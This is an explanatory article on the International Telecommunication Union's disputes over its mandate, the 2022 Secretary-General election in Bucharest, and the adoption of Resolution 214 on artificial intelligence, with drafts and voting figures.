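# The ITU's 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest and artificial intelligence in the ITU's mandate

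## How the ITU works and why its reach was disputed before 2022

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technologies. European governments founded it in 1865 to manage telegraph traffic across their borders, making it the oldest agency in the UN system. Its 193 member states met in Bucharest in the autumn of 2022, where they elected the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General over the Russian Rashid Ismailov. They also adopted Resolution 214, the first resolution on artificial intelligence (AI) from the ITU's highest conference. By then, governments had disagreed for more than a decade over how far the ITU's work should extend into digital technology. The same dispute had blocked an AI resolution in Dubai in 2018.

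### Three Sectors and one conference

The ITU's current jobs include assigning satellite orbits, coordinating technical standards and improving infrastructure in the developing world, according to the BBC's *UN elects first female tech agency secretary-general*. Three Sectors divide this work. The Radiocommunication Sector manages radio frequencies and orbital positions so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. The Standardization Sector (ITU-T) writes technical standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations. The Development Sector advises governments and trains people, mostly in poorer countries. Each Sector has an elected Director, and an elected Secretary-General heads the whole organisation.

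Most of the technical work happens in study groups, where experts from governments and companies draft standards. ITU-T had eleven study groups in 2022. Every four years, its World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly assigns them topics, called Questions. Temporary focus groups do preliminary work for study groups and can admit non-members.

The Plenipotentiary Conference is the body above the Sectors, and all member states meet there every four years for about three weeks. It sets the ITU's priorities and finances, and it elects the top officials and the 48 member states of the ITU Council, which governs until the next conference. Companies and other organisations can join the ITU as Sector Members and take part in the technical work, but they do not vote at Plenipotentiary Conferences. The 2018 conference drew more than 2,300 people from 180 countries, according to ICANN, the non-profit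 corporation that coordinates the Internet's domain names. ICANN's staff kept a useful daily account of the talks, though several of the proposals concerned ICANN's own powers.

Each state has one vote, but the conference tries to agree on texts by consensus. Regional groups submit joint proposals: CEPT for Europe, CITEL for the Americas, the RCC for Russia and its neighbours, and separate groups for the African, Arab and Asia-Pacific states. Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets. If no side gives way, either those words are deleted or the whole draft is abandoned.

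### What a resolution can do

The ITU's Constitution and Convention are treaties that bind the states that join them. The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), a separate treaty, are also binding on the states that join them. Resolutions rank lower. Under the standardization assembly's rules of procedure, published in ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2022), the Constitution prevails where texts conflict, followed by the Convention, the ITRs, the general rules for conferences, and finally the assembly's resolution.

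In a resolution of the Plenipotentiary Conference, the member states "instruct" the Secretary-General, the Directors or the Council to act, but only "invite" governments and companies to do so. An AI proposal that the Arab States made in 2022 used typical wording. Under it, the Director of the standardization bureau would have had to develop a framework of ethical principles for AI, and members would have been invited to consider opening their public datasets. A government could have ignored the invitation without breaking any rule. The ITU's technical Recommendations are also not binding until a state writes them into its own law.

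Resolutions have no legal force over any company, but delegations still fight over them through the night because staff time and study-group programmes follow from them. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022) adds that some governments can later use innocuous-looking text to push for new Internet standards they have wanted for years. Global Partners Digital is an advocacy group with a side in this dispute, but its point helps to explain why diplomats will spend days on a phrase.

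### A subject without a sharp edge

The ITU's standard phrase for its subject matter is "telecommunications/ICTs", where ICTs are information and communication technologies. The limits of that phrase are unclear, and the ITU does not describe itself consistently. The foreword to the 2022 proceedings presents it as the UN agency for telecommunications, while the foreword to ITU's *Resolution 22* (2022), a text from the same assembly, adds information and communication technologies. Read broadly, the second description covers almost anything with a computer in it.

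Dickinson (2018), in *Recap of the 2018 ITU Plenipotentiary*, gave electronic health services as an example of work that overlaps with another organization's. The ITU has a claim to these services because they run over networks, but they are also medicine, where the World Health Organization has expertise. She thought the ITU should lend its own expertise in such cases without taking over. That requires trust, and she noted that the ITU had lost some about ten years earlier by trying to enter the management of Internet addresses, which regional registries already handled.

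States also disagreed over individual terms. At the 2018 conference, some wanted ITU texts to refer to "frontier technologies", a term used elsewhere in the UN. Others objected that the term often covered biotechnology too. Buckridge (2018), in *ITU Plenipotentiary 2018*, reported that negotiators settled on "emerging telecommunications/ICTs" in numerous resolutions.

AI fits the phrase awkwardly. Sweden argued in 2018 that AI was out of scope because it was neither a telecommunications platform nor a service, only a technology that relied on platforms. Tanzania, speaking for the African group, replied in effect that the ITU had to act on AI because AI cannot spread without ICT infrastructure. Both descriptions are accurate, so no definition was going to settle the matter. Member states therefore renegotiate the ITU's mandate (the tasks they have given it through treaties and resolutions)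 with each new technology.

### The split of 2012

The worst of these disputes was over the ITRs, a treaty that a world conference in Dubai revised in December 2012. Fewer than half of the ITU's members signed the revised version. According to Global Partners Digital, those that did not sign did not support the inclusion of the Internet. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, said the United States and many others believed the text went too far into Internet governance, which they thought should be left to other institutions. ICANN's staff recalled that an argument about non-discriminatory access to telecommunications had led to the vote in Dubai. Datamation's *U.N. Group Attempts to Assert Control Over the Internet*, a roundup of press reports from the conference, described a rival camp, including China, Russia and Gulf Arab states, that wanted governments to have more power at all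 levels of Internet affairs.

A treaty binds only states that accept it, so some members were bound by the new version and others by the 1988 version. This split was still unresolved at the 2018 conference, where the Arab Group, with African backing, asked for another treaty conference. Europe and the Americas refused. ICANN's staff expected a close vote that both sides would prefer to avoid. The two sides compromised on an expert group that would report back in 2022, when the Bucharest conference had to take up the ITRs again.

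### Who should decide

The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about who should govern digital technology. In the multistakeholder model, governments share the work with companies, engineers and civil society. At ICANN, the usual example, governments sit on an advisory committee. Public Knowledge, which wants to keep the model, conceded that many governments outside Europe, the Americas, Oceania and Japan dislike it. They want governments to have the central role in deciding the public interest.

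Their case is stronger than the phrase "government control of the Internet" suggests. Companies in rich countries make most of the applications in question. Dickinson explained that many developing countries cannot yet tell which applications are useful and which are harmful, and that they doubt developed countries have their interests at heart but trust the ITU. A small state's vote also counts as much as a large one's in the ITU. Russia used this point in 2018, when it told the conference that developed countries should not dictate to developing countries what the organisation would do.

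Opponents of a wider role for the ITU object partly on grounds of competence. Most delegates to a Plenipotentiary Conference come from telecommunications or ICT ministries and are not specialists in finance, health or machine learning. Developed countries also feared that the ITU would duplicate bodies that already work. Participation was also disputed, because the ITU Council's working group on Internet policy admits only member states. According to ITU's *Minutes of the sixteenth Plenary Meeting* (2018), the United Kingdom, for CEPT, strongly supported opening the group to everyone, while South Africa, for the African group, wanted it left as it was. The group remained limited to member states.

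Neither camp acted entirely in line with its principles. The African, Arab and RCC groups usually wanted the ITU to do more, but they rejected a sentence proposed by the Americas that recognised small and community network operators, partly on grounds of national sovereignty. Europe and North America cited cost to block an update of cybersecurity guidance that many developing countries called useful. ICANN's staff, who mostly agreed with the European and North American delegations, thought this was when they were at their most negative.

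### AI comes in by another door

The ITU began its AI work without a decision by its member states. In 2017 it held the first AI for Good summit, on uses of AI for development. CEPT's *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) lists the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology prizes, and the Association for Computing Machinery among the partners. About twenty UN agencies came to the first summit and more than thirty to the second, in 2018. Houlin Zhao, then Secretary-General, told the 2018 conference that the ITU had organised both summits at industry's request and with its sponsorship, and that no member state had asked for them.

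Standards work also started quietly. During the 2018 talks, the European and American delegations argued that any mandate to set AI standards would be premature. The ITU's secretariat then confirmed that several study groups were already working on such standards, which ICANN's staff found "somewhat ironic". By March 2022 the assembly's list of Questions included AI functions in cable networks (Study Group 9), machine learning in the networks that will follow 5G (Study Group 13) and AI in multimedia applications (Study Group 16). Focus groups had taken up AI too. All of this work stayed fairly close to networks and media, which the ITU already handled.

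### The AI resolution that failed in 2018

The United States, Europe and other regions all brought proposals on AI to the 2018 conference, so some kind of resolution looked likely. Talks began amiably on 2 November, but by 6 November the word "regulatory" had become the main obstacle. The file list for ITU's *Proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) shows eleven revisions between 1 and 12 November.

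According to ITU's *Minutes of the seventeenth Plenary Meeting* (2018), three disputes remained when the draft reached the full conference on the evening of 15 November: the terms on which the ITU should continue holding AI for Good summits, a proposed AI Readiness Index, and the scope of the ITU's AI work. Informal talks settled the first two. On scope, a bracketed clause in the draft would have excluded "regulatory guidance or governance for AI technologies", as quoted by Buckridge.

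The United States wanted the limit because AI applications went far beyond the ITU's work. Canada, Japan, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom agreed. New Zealand added that the clause only marked out part of a very broad subject and did not reinterpret the Constitution. The African group, Russia (for the RCC), Saudi Arabia and Bahrain answered that the Constitution and Convention already defined the mandate and that a resolution should not narrow it. Tanzania also thought the fear of overreach was misplaced, since the ITU depends on its members' contributions and cannot act beyond its mandate.

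The ranking of texts became an issue when the United Arab Emirates asked the ITU's Legal Adviser whether a state could propose wording that restricted the organisation's scope. He replied that the Constitution and Convention bound the conference. He later added that the clause was so broad that it could in practice keep the ITU from carrying out core activities, especially standardization. The American delegate correctly observed that he had not said the clause conflicted with either treaty, but the warning about standardization was harder to dismiss.

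To save the text, Zhao repeated that it was too early to regulate AI and that the ITU would start such work only if industry asked. He then proposed replacing the disputed paragraph with an instruction to the Council to study where the ITU could contribute. South Africa, Jordan, Tanzania and Ghana could accept that, but the United States could not, because it wanted all member states to settle the scope, not just the Council's limited membership. The chairman closed the debate without a resolution, and the meeting ended at 5.25 in the morning.

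According to ICANN's summary, Europe and the Americas opposed the draft as premature. The ITU minutes suggest a narrower disagreement, since those delegations would have accepted a resolution that included the exclusion. CEPT preferred no resolution to one without the exclusion, and Tanzania preferred no resolution to a restrictive one, so both camps could accept having none. Japan pointed out that existing AI studies would continue either way. They did, without the limit that some states had requested.

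### A second attempt in March 2022

The Arab States tried again at the standardization assembly in Geneva, held from 1 to 9 March 2022. Their draft supported continued AI work in the study groups, training for developing countries and the framework of ethical principles. The Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2020 (WTSA-20)* (2022), a guide to the proposals, warned that because the text named no particular market or technology, it could justify new work in every area of ITU-T.

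A committee of the assembly sent forward ITU's *Draft New Resolution* (2022), on artificial intelligence, on 8 March, the day before the close, but the assembly did not adopt it. The only two new resolutions in the ITU proceedings concern the reorganisation of study groups and a common emergency number for Africa. The list of adopted texts does not show why the AI draft failed, but the Internet Society had complained about its open-ended scope, and the United States had made a similar complaint in Dubai.

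## The election of Doreen Bogdan-Martin over Rashid Ismailov

Six months later the member states met in Bucharest, where they elected a new head of the ITU in the first week. The incumbent, Houlin Zhao, was near the end of his second four-year term, and the ITU's rules do not allow a third. The only candidates to succeed him were Bogdan-Martin, who had worked at the ITU for most of her career, and Ismailov, a telecommunications executive and former deputy minister.

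### An insider and an executive

Bogdan-Martin joined the ITU's development bureau in 1993, according to Dawn's *First woman to lead UN’s telecom agency* (2022), an AFP report. From 2008 to 2018 she ran the department for strategic planning and membership. She organised conferences and served as secretary to the Plenipotentiary Conference and the Council, so many delegates would have known her before she ran for any office. In 2018 the member states elected her Director of the development bureau. In June 2022 she announced 426 pledges, worth 26 billion dollars, towards closing the digital divide.

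Zhao's *Candidacy for the post of Secretary-General* (2021), the note that put Bogdan-Martin's papers before the conference, includes her vision statement. Its first aim was universal connectivity, followed by partnerships with other organisations and better management. In a written interview for ITU News Magazine's *Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022), she said her "primary ambition is to include those currently excluded", and that 2.7 billion people were still offline. She promised to involve civil society and young people in the ITU's planning, and to lead "without political agenda". Global Partners Digital saw her commitment to the multistakeholder model as a hallmark of her campaign, although her written programme mostly refers to partnerships.

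Ismailov came from industry. His curriculum vitae, which Zhao circulated in a second *Candidacy for the post of Secretary-General* (2021), lists jobs at Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei before he entered Russia's communications ministry in 2013. He was deputy minister from 2014 to 2018. When Russia nominated him in May 2021, he was president of VimpelCom, a large Russian mobile operator. He had also led Russia's delegation to the ITU and chaired the ITU Council in 2018.

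Ismailov called his programme "Five Steps to the ICTs Humanization". In it he argued that governments and companies had been so intent on spreading technology that they had neglected the people who use it, and that the ITU should help to restore trust. The first step was a "human-centric digital economy and society". Much of the rest was similar to Bogdan-Martin's position. Both candidates wanted everyone to have access by 2030, and Ismailov also promised to work with business and with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the engineers' body that writes the Internet's core protocols.

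The difference is clearer in his interview with the magazine, where he said the ITU should not be "a bureaucracy inscribed in a unipolar world". He argued that most member states lack the "digital sovereignty" to play an independent role, and that the ITU is their last hope because each country has one vote. He compared digital regulation to the codes for aviation and outer space, where no country can pursue only its own ends. He asked readers to imagine a corporation shutting off their apps, cloud storage and finally their identity. Many Western technology companies had left Russia that spring, though he did not mention them.

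As a practical offer to small states, Ismailov also proposed limiting elected officials to two terms, even if they changed posts, with an exception for those already in office. By his count, the ITU's elected officials had come from only 24 countries since its foundation, and 169 members had never supplied one.

### What they said about AI

Neither candidate said much about AI. Bogdan-Martin's vision statement mentions it once, in a list of technologies the ITU should understand better, alongside 5G, 6G and the Internet of Things. Her interview has a similar list. She did not say how the ITU should use its AI expertise beyond advising members, and she proposed no rules.

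Under his third priority, on managing risks, Ismailov called for "unified international rules" on drones and on autonomous systems, physical or virtual, "with the elements of Artificial Intelligence". The rules would include both technical regulations and ethical codes, and the ITU would develop recommendations for updating national laws. His proposal was close to what the United States had tried to exclude in 2018.

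Ismailov's AI proposal takes up one bullet point in a five-page programme, and his magazine interview does not mention AI by name. Voters were probably not choosing between two AI policies, although Ismailov, who lost, was the candidate with a specific plan for regulating AI through the ITU.

### Why the race looked like a contest over the Internet

In May 2021, Russia nominated Ismailov to succeed the Chinese national who held the ITU's top post. A month later, on 28 June, the Russian and Chinese presidents issued a joint statement on subjects ranging from missiles to tourism. One sentence calls for enhancing the role of the ITU and strengthening the two countries' representation in its governing bodies, according to an unofficial repost of the text, The Kremlin Stories' *Joint Statement of the Russia and the China on the Twentieth Anniversary* (2021).

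A second joint statement, made in Beijing on 4 February 2022, linked the ITU more directly to control of the Internet. As the Russian state news agency TASS quoted it, the two governments rejected limits on their sovereign right to regulate "national segments of the Internet" and wanted "greater participation of the International Telecommunication Union in addressing these issues".

How much participation the two countries wanted is open to interpretation. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, thought they wanted the ITU to replace ICANN. The quoted sentence does not call for that, but Russia had made similar proposals before. ICANN (2022) quoted a statement that Russia and others, such as Brazil, had repeatedly proposed making ICANN answerable to the international community, for example through the ITU.

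The election also followed a dispute over New IP, a Chinese proposal for a new Internet protocol. Its long-term aim was to replace TCP/IP, the protocols on which the Internet has run for decades. According to DENIC's *Q2/2021* (2021), a review by the registry for German domain names, China first took the proposal to the IETF, which rejected it. New IP then reached an ITU-T study group through a focus group, and the study group rejected it in March 2021. In April, the G7 countries issued their first joint declaration on digital technical standards. Western governments saw New IP as an example of how a standards question could become a question about state control.

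The United States campaigned hard for Bogdan-Martin. President Biden endorsed her, which The Geneva Observer thought unusual because Washington often backs Americans for such posts but the White House itself rarely does. In her *Acceptance speech*, she thanked the nine American agencies that had come to Bucharest. *Russia and ITU* (2022), a Moscow publication, carried an article by Ismailov and another on why leading the organisation was so important to the United States.

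Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, seven months before the vote. Some members tried to stop Russian candidates from running, but according to Dawn the others blocked the attempt. The election became a test of Russia's standing in the UN, even though the ITU has nothing to do with the war.

*Behind the Race to Run the UN's Internet Agency*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, described the candidates as having "diametrically opposed visions". That description fits their governments' positions better than the candidates' own programmes, which overlap on access, investment and cooperation with industry. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also saw a geopolitical contest but pointed out that bodies other than the ITU make the decisions on the Internet's technical governance.

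### The ballot of 29 September

Bogdan-Martin won in the first round with 139 votes to Ismailov's 25, according to the ITU's results page (2022). The required majority was 83, with 172 member states present and voting.

The required majority was 83 because the ITU counted only the 164 votes cast for the two candidates. A majority of all 172 states voting would have been 87. The other eight states presumably submitted blank or invalid papers, and a further 21 of the ITU's 193 members did not take part. Bogdan-Martin won 85 per cent of the votes for a candidate, 81 per cent of the states voting and 72 per cent of the whole membership.

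Some accounts get the vote count wrong. In CircleID's *ITU Secretary-General Elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, Anthony Rutkowski, a former adviser to two Secretaries-General, correctly gave the total as 164 but wrote that only 15 countries had voted for Ismailov, possibly because he received about 15% of the vote. *ITU elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin as next SG*, from ABU, an Asia-Pacific broadcasters' association, reports 139 votes out of 172 cast, which could lead a reader to think that 33 states had backed her opponent.

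Bogdan-Martin became the first woman to lead the ITU and the first American since 1965. People in the industry had expected her to win but not by so much, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU*. The conference also elected Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania as her deputy, with 105 votes to 59 for Chaesub Lee of South Korea and 12 for Gisa Fuatai Purcell of Samoa.

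### What the margin can tell us

American politicians treated the result as a verdict on how the Internet should be governed. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it "a huge win for digital freedom". Rob Frieden, an emeritus professor of telecommunications and law, thought it might be a mandate for the ITU to stick to its core work on standards, spectrum and development.

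The vote count makes both claims doubtful. Only 54 member states did not vote for Bogdan-Martin, whether they backed Ismailov, voted for neither candidate or took no part. Africa alone has 54 states, and the Arab countries outside Africa bring the total to about 65. Even if all the states that did not vote for her were African or Arab, around ten others from those groups must have done so, and the true number is probably much higher. In 2018 both groups had wanted the ITU to do more on AI, so some governments that favoured a wider mandate were evidently willing to vote for the American.

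The conference also rejected proposals for closer coordination with multistakeholder bodies, as Global Partners Digital reported. Most members may not have opposed Bogdan-Martin's approach, because a determined minority can block a resolution. But her election majority did not lead to the adoption of these proposals.

Russia's isolation over Ukraine explains more of the result than Bogdan-Martin's personal appeal does. Global Partners Digital called Ismailov's 25 votes historically low and saw the same pattern in other international bodies. CENTR, the association of European domain registries, noted in *New ITU Secretary General* (2022) that Russia also lost its seat on the ITU Council at the conference. That loss is better evidence of isolation, because Russia was not facing a well-liked American official in the Council vote.

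Yet the members had refused to bar Russian candidates, and their later decisions on them were mixed. At the standardization assembly in 2024, Ukraine led a successful move to keep Russians out of the leadership of study groups for 2025 to 2028. Perepechko reported in *The Russians will not be able to lead the International Telecommunication Union* that 40 countries supported the move, a large bloc but far fewer than the 139 that had voted for Bogdan-Martin. In November 2025 the ITU's development conference appointed three Russian experts to leadership posts, according to RCC's *WTDC-25 Appoints Russian Experts to Key ITU-D Leadership Posts* (2025). The figure of 40 comes from a Ukrainian government ministry and the 2025 account from Russia's regional group, so each had reason to present its success as important.

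Most governments may also simply have wanted the person they knew. Rutkowski compared the vote with the 1959 election of Gerald Gross, another American who had already held senior elected office at the ITU. Bogdan-Martin had spent nearly four years running the bureau that helps developing countries, which have most of the votes. Global Partners Digital thought their support reflected her record there. Ismailov had chaired the Council but had never worked for the organisation.

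Experience alone did not win elections in Bucharest. Lee had directed the ITU's standardization bureau for eight years and still lost heavily to Lamanauskas, who had worked in the secretariat but never held elected office there. That contest is also weak evidence about support for different models of Internet governance, since neither Lithuania nor South Korea was campaigning for state control of the Internet.

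The ITU holds its elections by secret ballot and publishes only the vote totals. Nobody outside a delegation can check whether a state that voted for Bogdan-Martin had condemned the invasion, opposed a wider ITU mandate in 2018, or received help from her bureau. An open vote would allow those comparisons, although a government might still have had several reasons for its choice.

The result is even harder to interpret because voters who wanted to punish Russia, protect the multistakeholder model or promote an experienced official all had the same candidate. A race between a Russian insider and an American newcomer would have split some of those voters. On the available evidence, the war and Bogdan-Martin's record probably both mattered a good deal, while the evidence that voters were choosing a governance model is the weakest. The voting figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

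### What a Secretary-General can do

The Secretary-General manages the ITU and is its legal representative. Rutkowski's CircleID article describes the ITU as a federation of four largely autonomous bodies and says the Secretary-General runs only the General Secretariat. Member states elect the Directors of the three bureaux separately, so she cannot choose them. She takes direction from the Plenipotentiary Conference and the Council, and has no vote in either. She cannot approve a technical standard, amend a treaty or add a task to the mandate.

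She does have staff, a budget that the members approve, and the standing to bring governments and companies together. As secretary-general, Zhao was able to start the AI for Good summits without a request from any member state, but he could not keep the 2018 AI resolution from failing.

Bogdan-Martin faced the same limits in her plans for a more open ITU. She could invite civil society to events and consult it on the secretariat's own programmes, but she could not admit it to the Council's working group on Internet policy, because only the member states could change that group's rules.

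Ismailov would have been no freer than Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General. He could have had his staff draft international rules for AI systems and argued for them in every region, but he would then have had to bring them to the same divided governments.

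## What the Bucharest conference decided about AI

In Bucharest, member governments agreed on an AI resolution in which they mostly told the ITU to continue work it had already started. Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), is about four pages long, and roughly half is preamble. The rest consists of one decision in two parts, instructions to ITU officials and invitations to members.

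### Two lines of work

Under the central clause, the ITU "should, within its mandate and core competencies", continue its work on AI related to telecommunications/ICTs, including studies, information-sharing and training on AI that makes networks more efficient. An operator might, for instance, use machine learning to predict traffic and power down equipment when few people are online. The ITU should also "foster a telecommunication/ICT ecosystem for deployment of AI technologies", which means helping to build the networks that AI services need. A rural clinic, for example, needs a reliable connection to use a diagnostic program in a distant data centre.

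The first part covers more than network efficiency, which follows the word "including" and is therefore only an example. Other AI work could qualify if someone can relate it to telecommunications/ICTs. The members narrowed this by instructing the Secretary-General "to focus" the ITU's AI efforts on networks that support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient. She could still do other things, but work far from those two subjects would be awkward to justify under that wording.

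One instruction goes beyond networks. The Secretary-General must continue to work with other UN agencies on AI for sustainable development, for example through AI for Good and the AI Repository, an ITU collection of practical applications that can be in farming or medicine as well as telecommunications. This may have been the most useful line in the resolution for the staff, because it gave the secretariat written authority for AI for Good, which it had started on its own.

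The Secretary-General must also share advice, particularly with developing countries, on using AI to support telecommunications/ICTs. She reports to the Council every year on "any ITU activities related to AI", and must also report to the next Plenipotentiary Conference. The Council's only task under Resolution 214 is to include her report in the documents that go to member states. The resolution does not require her to get their approval before the ITU carries out these activities.

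### The limits and the omissions

The reference to the ITU's mandate adds little, since the ITU cannot act outside it anyway, as Tanzania had argued in 2018. "Core competencies" could be stricter, because a subject could fall within the broad purposes in the ITU's Constitution even if the ITU's engineers and spectrum managers know little about it. But neither Resolution 214 nor the glossary attached to the strategic plan defines the phrase, so states that disagreed about the ITU's role could all accept it.

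In the preamble, the members noted that other organisations were already working on AI. They named UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency; the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative; and Joint Technical Committee 1, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC run together. A separate paragraph lists UN bodies with roles in particular fields, such as the World Health Organization in electronic health services. These paragraphs are not binding, but a delegate could cite them to argue that a proposed ITU project would duplicate someone else's work.

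Resolution 214 does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "ethics" or "regulation". The nearest equivalent is "challenges", which occurs twice, both times after "opportunities". The resolution also does not mention dangers from advanced models. The conference closed on 14 October 2022, less than seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most telecommunications ministries were not yet thinking about such models.

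The operative clauses do not mention technical standards, although several ITU-T study groups were already writing them for AI. The study groups could continue under a general instruction to the three Directors to keep supporting their Sectors' work on AI.

Resolution 214 did not give the ITU any new power, and ITU's *Final Acts of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (2022) contain decisions and resolutions but no treaty amendments. In their *Proposals for the work of the conference* (2022), Canada and the United States had asked for no change to the purposes listed in the Constitution, which they thought already had enough "clarity, completeness, and flexibility". The African group did not want to change the Constitution either.

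Opponents of the 2012 ITRs had another reason to avoid amendments. Any state that ratified an amendment would also have consented to be bound by the 2012 ITRs, according to the Internet Society's *ITU Plenipotentiary 2022 Summary Issues* (2022), a guide to the proposals as of the opening day.

### Three drafts

The conference received three drafts of an AI resolution: one from the African group, one from CEPT, and one from Canada and the United States. The Arab States, whose own AI resolution had failed in March, did not submit another. The RCC did not submit a draft either, although Russia's candidate for Secretary-General had called for international rules on autonomous systems.

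Most of the final wording comes from Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (5 September 2022). Its title, two lines of work, instruction "to focus" and list of four outside bodies are nearly the same as those in the final text. The two governments described what the ITU should do and added one line to keep it within its mandate and core competencies. They did not ask to exclude AI regulation and governance, the demand that had blocked agreement in 2018. This approach was easier for the African group and Russia to accept.

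Negotiators broadened the draft's description of the ITU's work on AI. The two governments had wanted the ITU "to continue to examine" how AI could make networks more efficient, but under the final text it continues "the work on AI related to telecommunications/ICTs". Negotiators also dropped a preamble paragraph crediting the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO with guidance on "the responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", which was the draft's only reference to whether people could trust AI systems.

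CEPT's draft, from 9 August, was more restrictive. It asked the conference to recognise that many of the social, economic and ethical issues AI raises lie "outside the mandate of the ITU" and that other institutions were dealing with them. Another paragraph made national governments responsible for setting regulatory frameworks. The conference dropped both passages but kept the "core competencies" limit, which was in both the European and North American drafts.

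The missing CEPT sentence would have recorded that all the members, including those that wanted a wider mandate, regarded much of AI policy as the responsibility of other organisations. It was only preamble, so it would not have stopped any project. But without it, a government can still argue that AI ethics belongs at the ITU, and its opponents have to rely on a vaguer phrase.

The reporting requirement in the final text covers all AI activities, which is more than the Europeans had asked for. Their draft would have required annual reports only on activities with "a significant strategic or financial impact" on the ITU.

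The African group proposed a new version of the text that had failed in Dubai. According to the Internet Society's summary, it would have required the Secretary-General to set up mechanisms to reduce AI risks, continue the AI for Good summit and create a repository of AI projects for development. The ITU would also have produced a toolkit for governments and studied AI's economic and social effects, especially in developing countries. The Internet Society warned that the subject of AI was broad enough "to include almost anything", and advised anyone worried about the ITU regulating computer applications to watch this draft.

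That warning was fair about the scope, but the African draft also described national regulation of AI as each state's sovereign right, so it was hardly a plan for the ITU to bypass governments in regulating AI. The final text includes AI for Good and the repository, but not the risk mechanisms, the toolkit or the impact studies.

Delegates disputed some of this during the second week. According to *The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022), a summary by the technology-policy consultancy Access Partnership, they worried about exceeding the ITU's mandate. They disagreed over whether the ITU should raise awareness of AI's economic and social impact, because other organisations were already doing so. Some states wanted the ITU to have a larger role.

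The conference's document register lists ITU's *Consolidated proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A negotiating group produced ITU's *Draft new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 6 October, eight days before the conference closed. The ITU restricts that draft to member accounts, so the public cannot see which delegation removed what. The Europeans may have dropped their sentence on ethics in exchange for the Africans dropping the impact studies, but this is a guess based on the drafts and the result.

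### The route through the Internet resolutions

The Arab States tried to widen the mandate through two older resolutions. Resolution 101 covers networks that use the Internet Protocol, and Resolution 102 covers the ITU's role in Internet policy, including domain names and addresses. The Arab States proposed adding the same technologies to both: 5G, AI, the Internet of Things, big data, cloud computing and "over-the-top" services, which are applications such as WhatsApp that run on other companies' networks.

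The Internet Society was not very concerned about the list in Resolution 101, since the ITU was already involved in those areas. The proposal for Resolution 102 mattered more, because that resolution directs the Council's working group on Internet policy. Adding the list would have made AI one of the group's subjects. The Arab States also wanted to turn the group into an "outcomes-oriented platform" that could write recommendations, guidance and policy frameworks, and to keep it open only to member states. They wanted to present Resolution 102 to the UN General Assembly as a framework for cooperation between governments.

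Together, these changes would have let governments draft international AI policy without companies or civil society present. Although the policy would not have been binding, this was a much larger role than any in Resolution 214, and it would have come from a resolution whose title does not mention AI.

The conference did not accept the list. In the ITU's Final Acts, neither Resolution 101 nor Resolution 102 mentions AI, 5G or big data. Cloud computing appears once, in the preamble to Resolution 101, as an example of progress in Internet applications. Both resolutions instead use the phrase "new and emerging telecommunications/ICTs", which is close to the 2018 compromise wording. Under Resolution 101, the Secretary-General must report each year on how these technologies affect Internet Protocol networks. Under Resolution 102, she must take account of them in international discussions on managing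 Internet resources.

This includes AI if AI counts as an ICT, a question on which Sweden and Tanzania had disagreed in Dubai. The conference did not adopt the list the Arab States wanted, but they can still argue that the general phrase covers everything on it.

Europe wanted to delete the aim of increasing "the role of ITU in Internet governance" from both resolutions, and to move ICANN, the IETF and similar bodies from a footnote into the main text. The Arab States wanted to delete the footnote. The conference kept both the aim and the footnote.

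Other proposals would have moved the ITU towards data and software. The Arab and African groups each proposed a resolution on a "data divide" between developed and developing countries. The Arab version covered AI, big data and cloud computing, and the Internet Society thought it could extend the ITU's work to content, which had clearly been outside the mandate. Laos, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam wanted the ITU to be "the leading organization" for technical standards on digital platforms. The conference adopted six new resolutions, none of them on either subject.

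### The working group and the treaty

Under the revised Resolution 102, the Council's Internet working group is still "limited to Member States, with open consultation to all stakeholders". In practice, before a meeting, outsiders can comment on topics that the group has chosen. CEPT had proposed opening the first half of each meeting to all stakeholders and the second half to all ITU members, including companies. The Americas had proposed admitting Sector Members.

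The members agreed only that the group should "strengthen its work". They gave it no new authority to issue policy frameworks, so the Arab and African states did not get the "outcomes-oriented" body they wanted. Europe and the Americas also failed to open the group.

The conference also had to decide what to do about the ITRs, the treaty that had split the membership in 2012. The Arab States proposed a working group to draft a new version, possibly followed by a treaty conference between 2024 and 2026. The African group wanted the existing expert group to work on a single text and report to the 2026 conference. CEPT opposed any further review without broad consensus, and the Americas wanted to end the expert group. Global Partners Digital reported that the conference agreed to reconvene the expert group and told the Council to revise the group's terms of reference in 2023.

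This outcome left only a slim possibility of binding rules. The Arab proposal would have extended the review to "new and emerging issues", which could have included AI. But an expert group cannot change a treaty, and the Internet Society did not expect proposals affecting the Internet to reach consensus at a new treaty conference.

### AI in the strategic plan

The strategic plan for 2024–2027, an annex to Resolution 71, does not mention AI. Its two goals are "Universal Connectivity", which is about access to affordable, secure networks, and "Sustainable Digital Transformation", which is about using those networks to help people and societies develop. The plan sets twelve targets for 2030 under these goals, including broadband for every household, Internet access for every school and digital skills for most people.

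The ITU's planned spending is divided among five priorities:

| Priority | Million Swiss francs, 2024–2027 | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectrum use for space and terrestrial services | 235.0 | 36.1% |
| International telecommunication numbering resources | 13.2 | 2.0% |
| Inclusive and secure infrastructure and services | 191.6 | 29.4% |
| Digital applications | 82.8 | 12.7% |
| Enabling environment | 136.5 | 21.0% |

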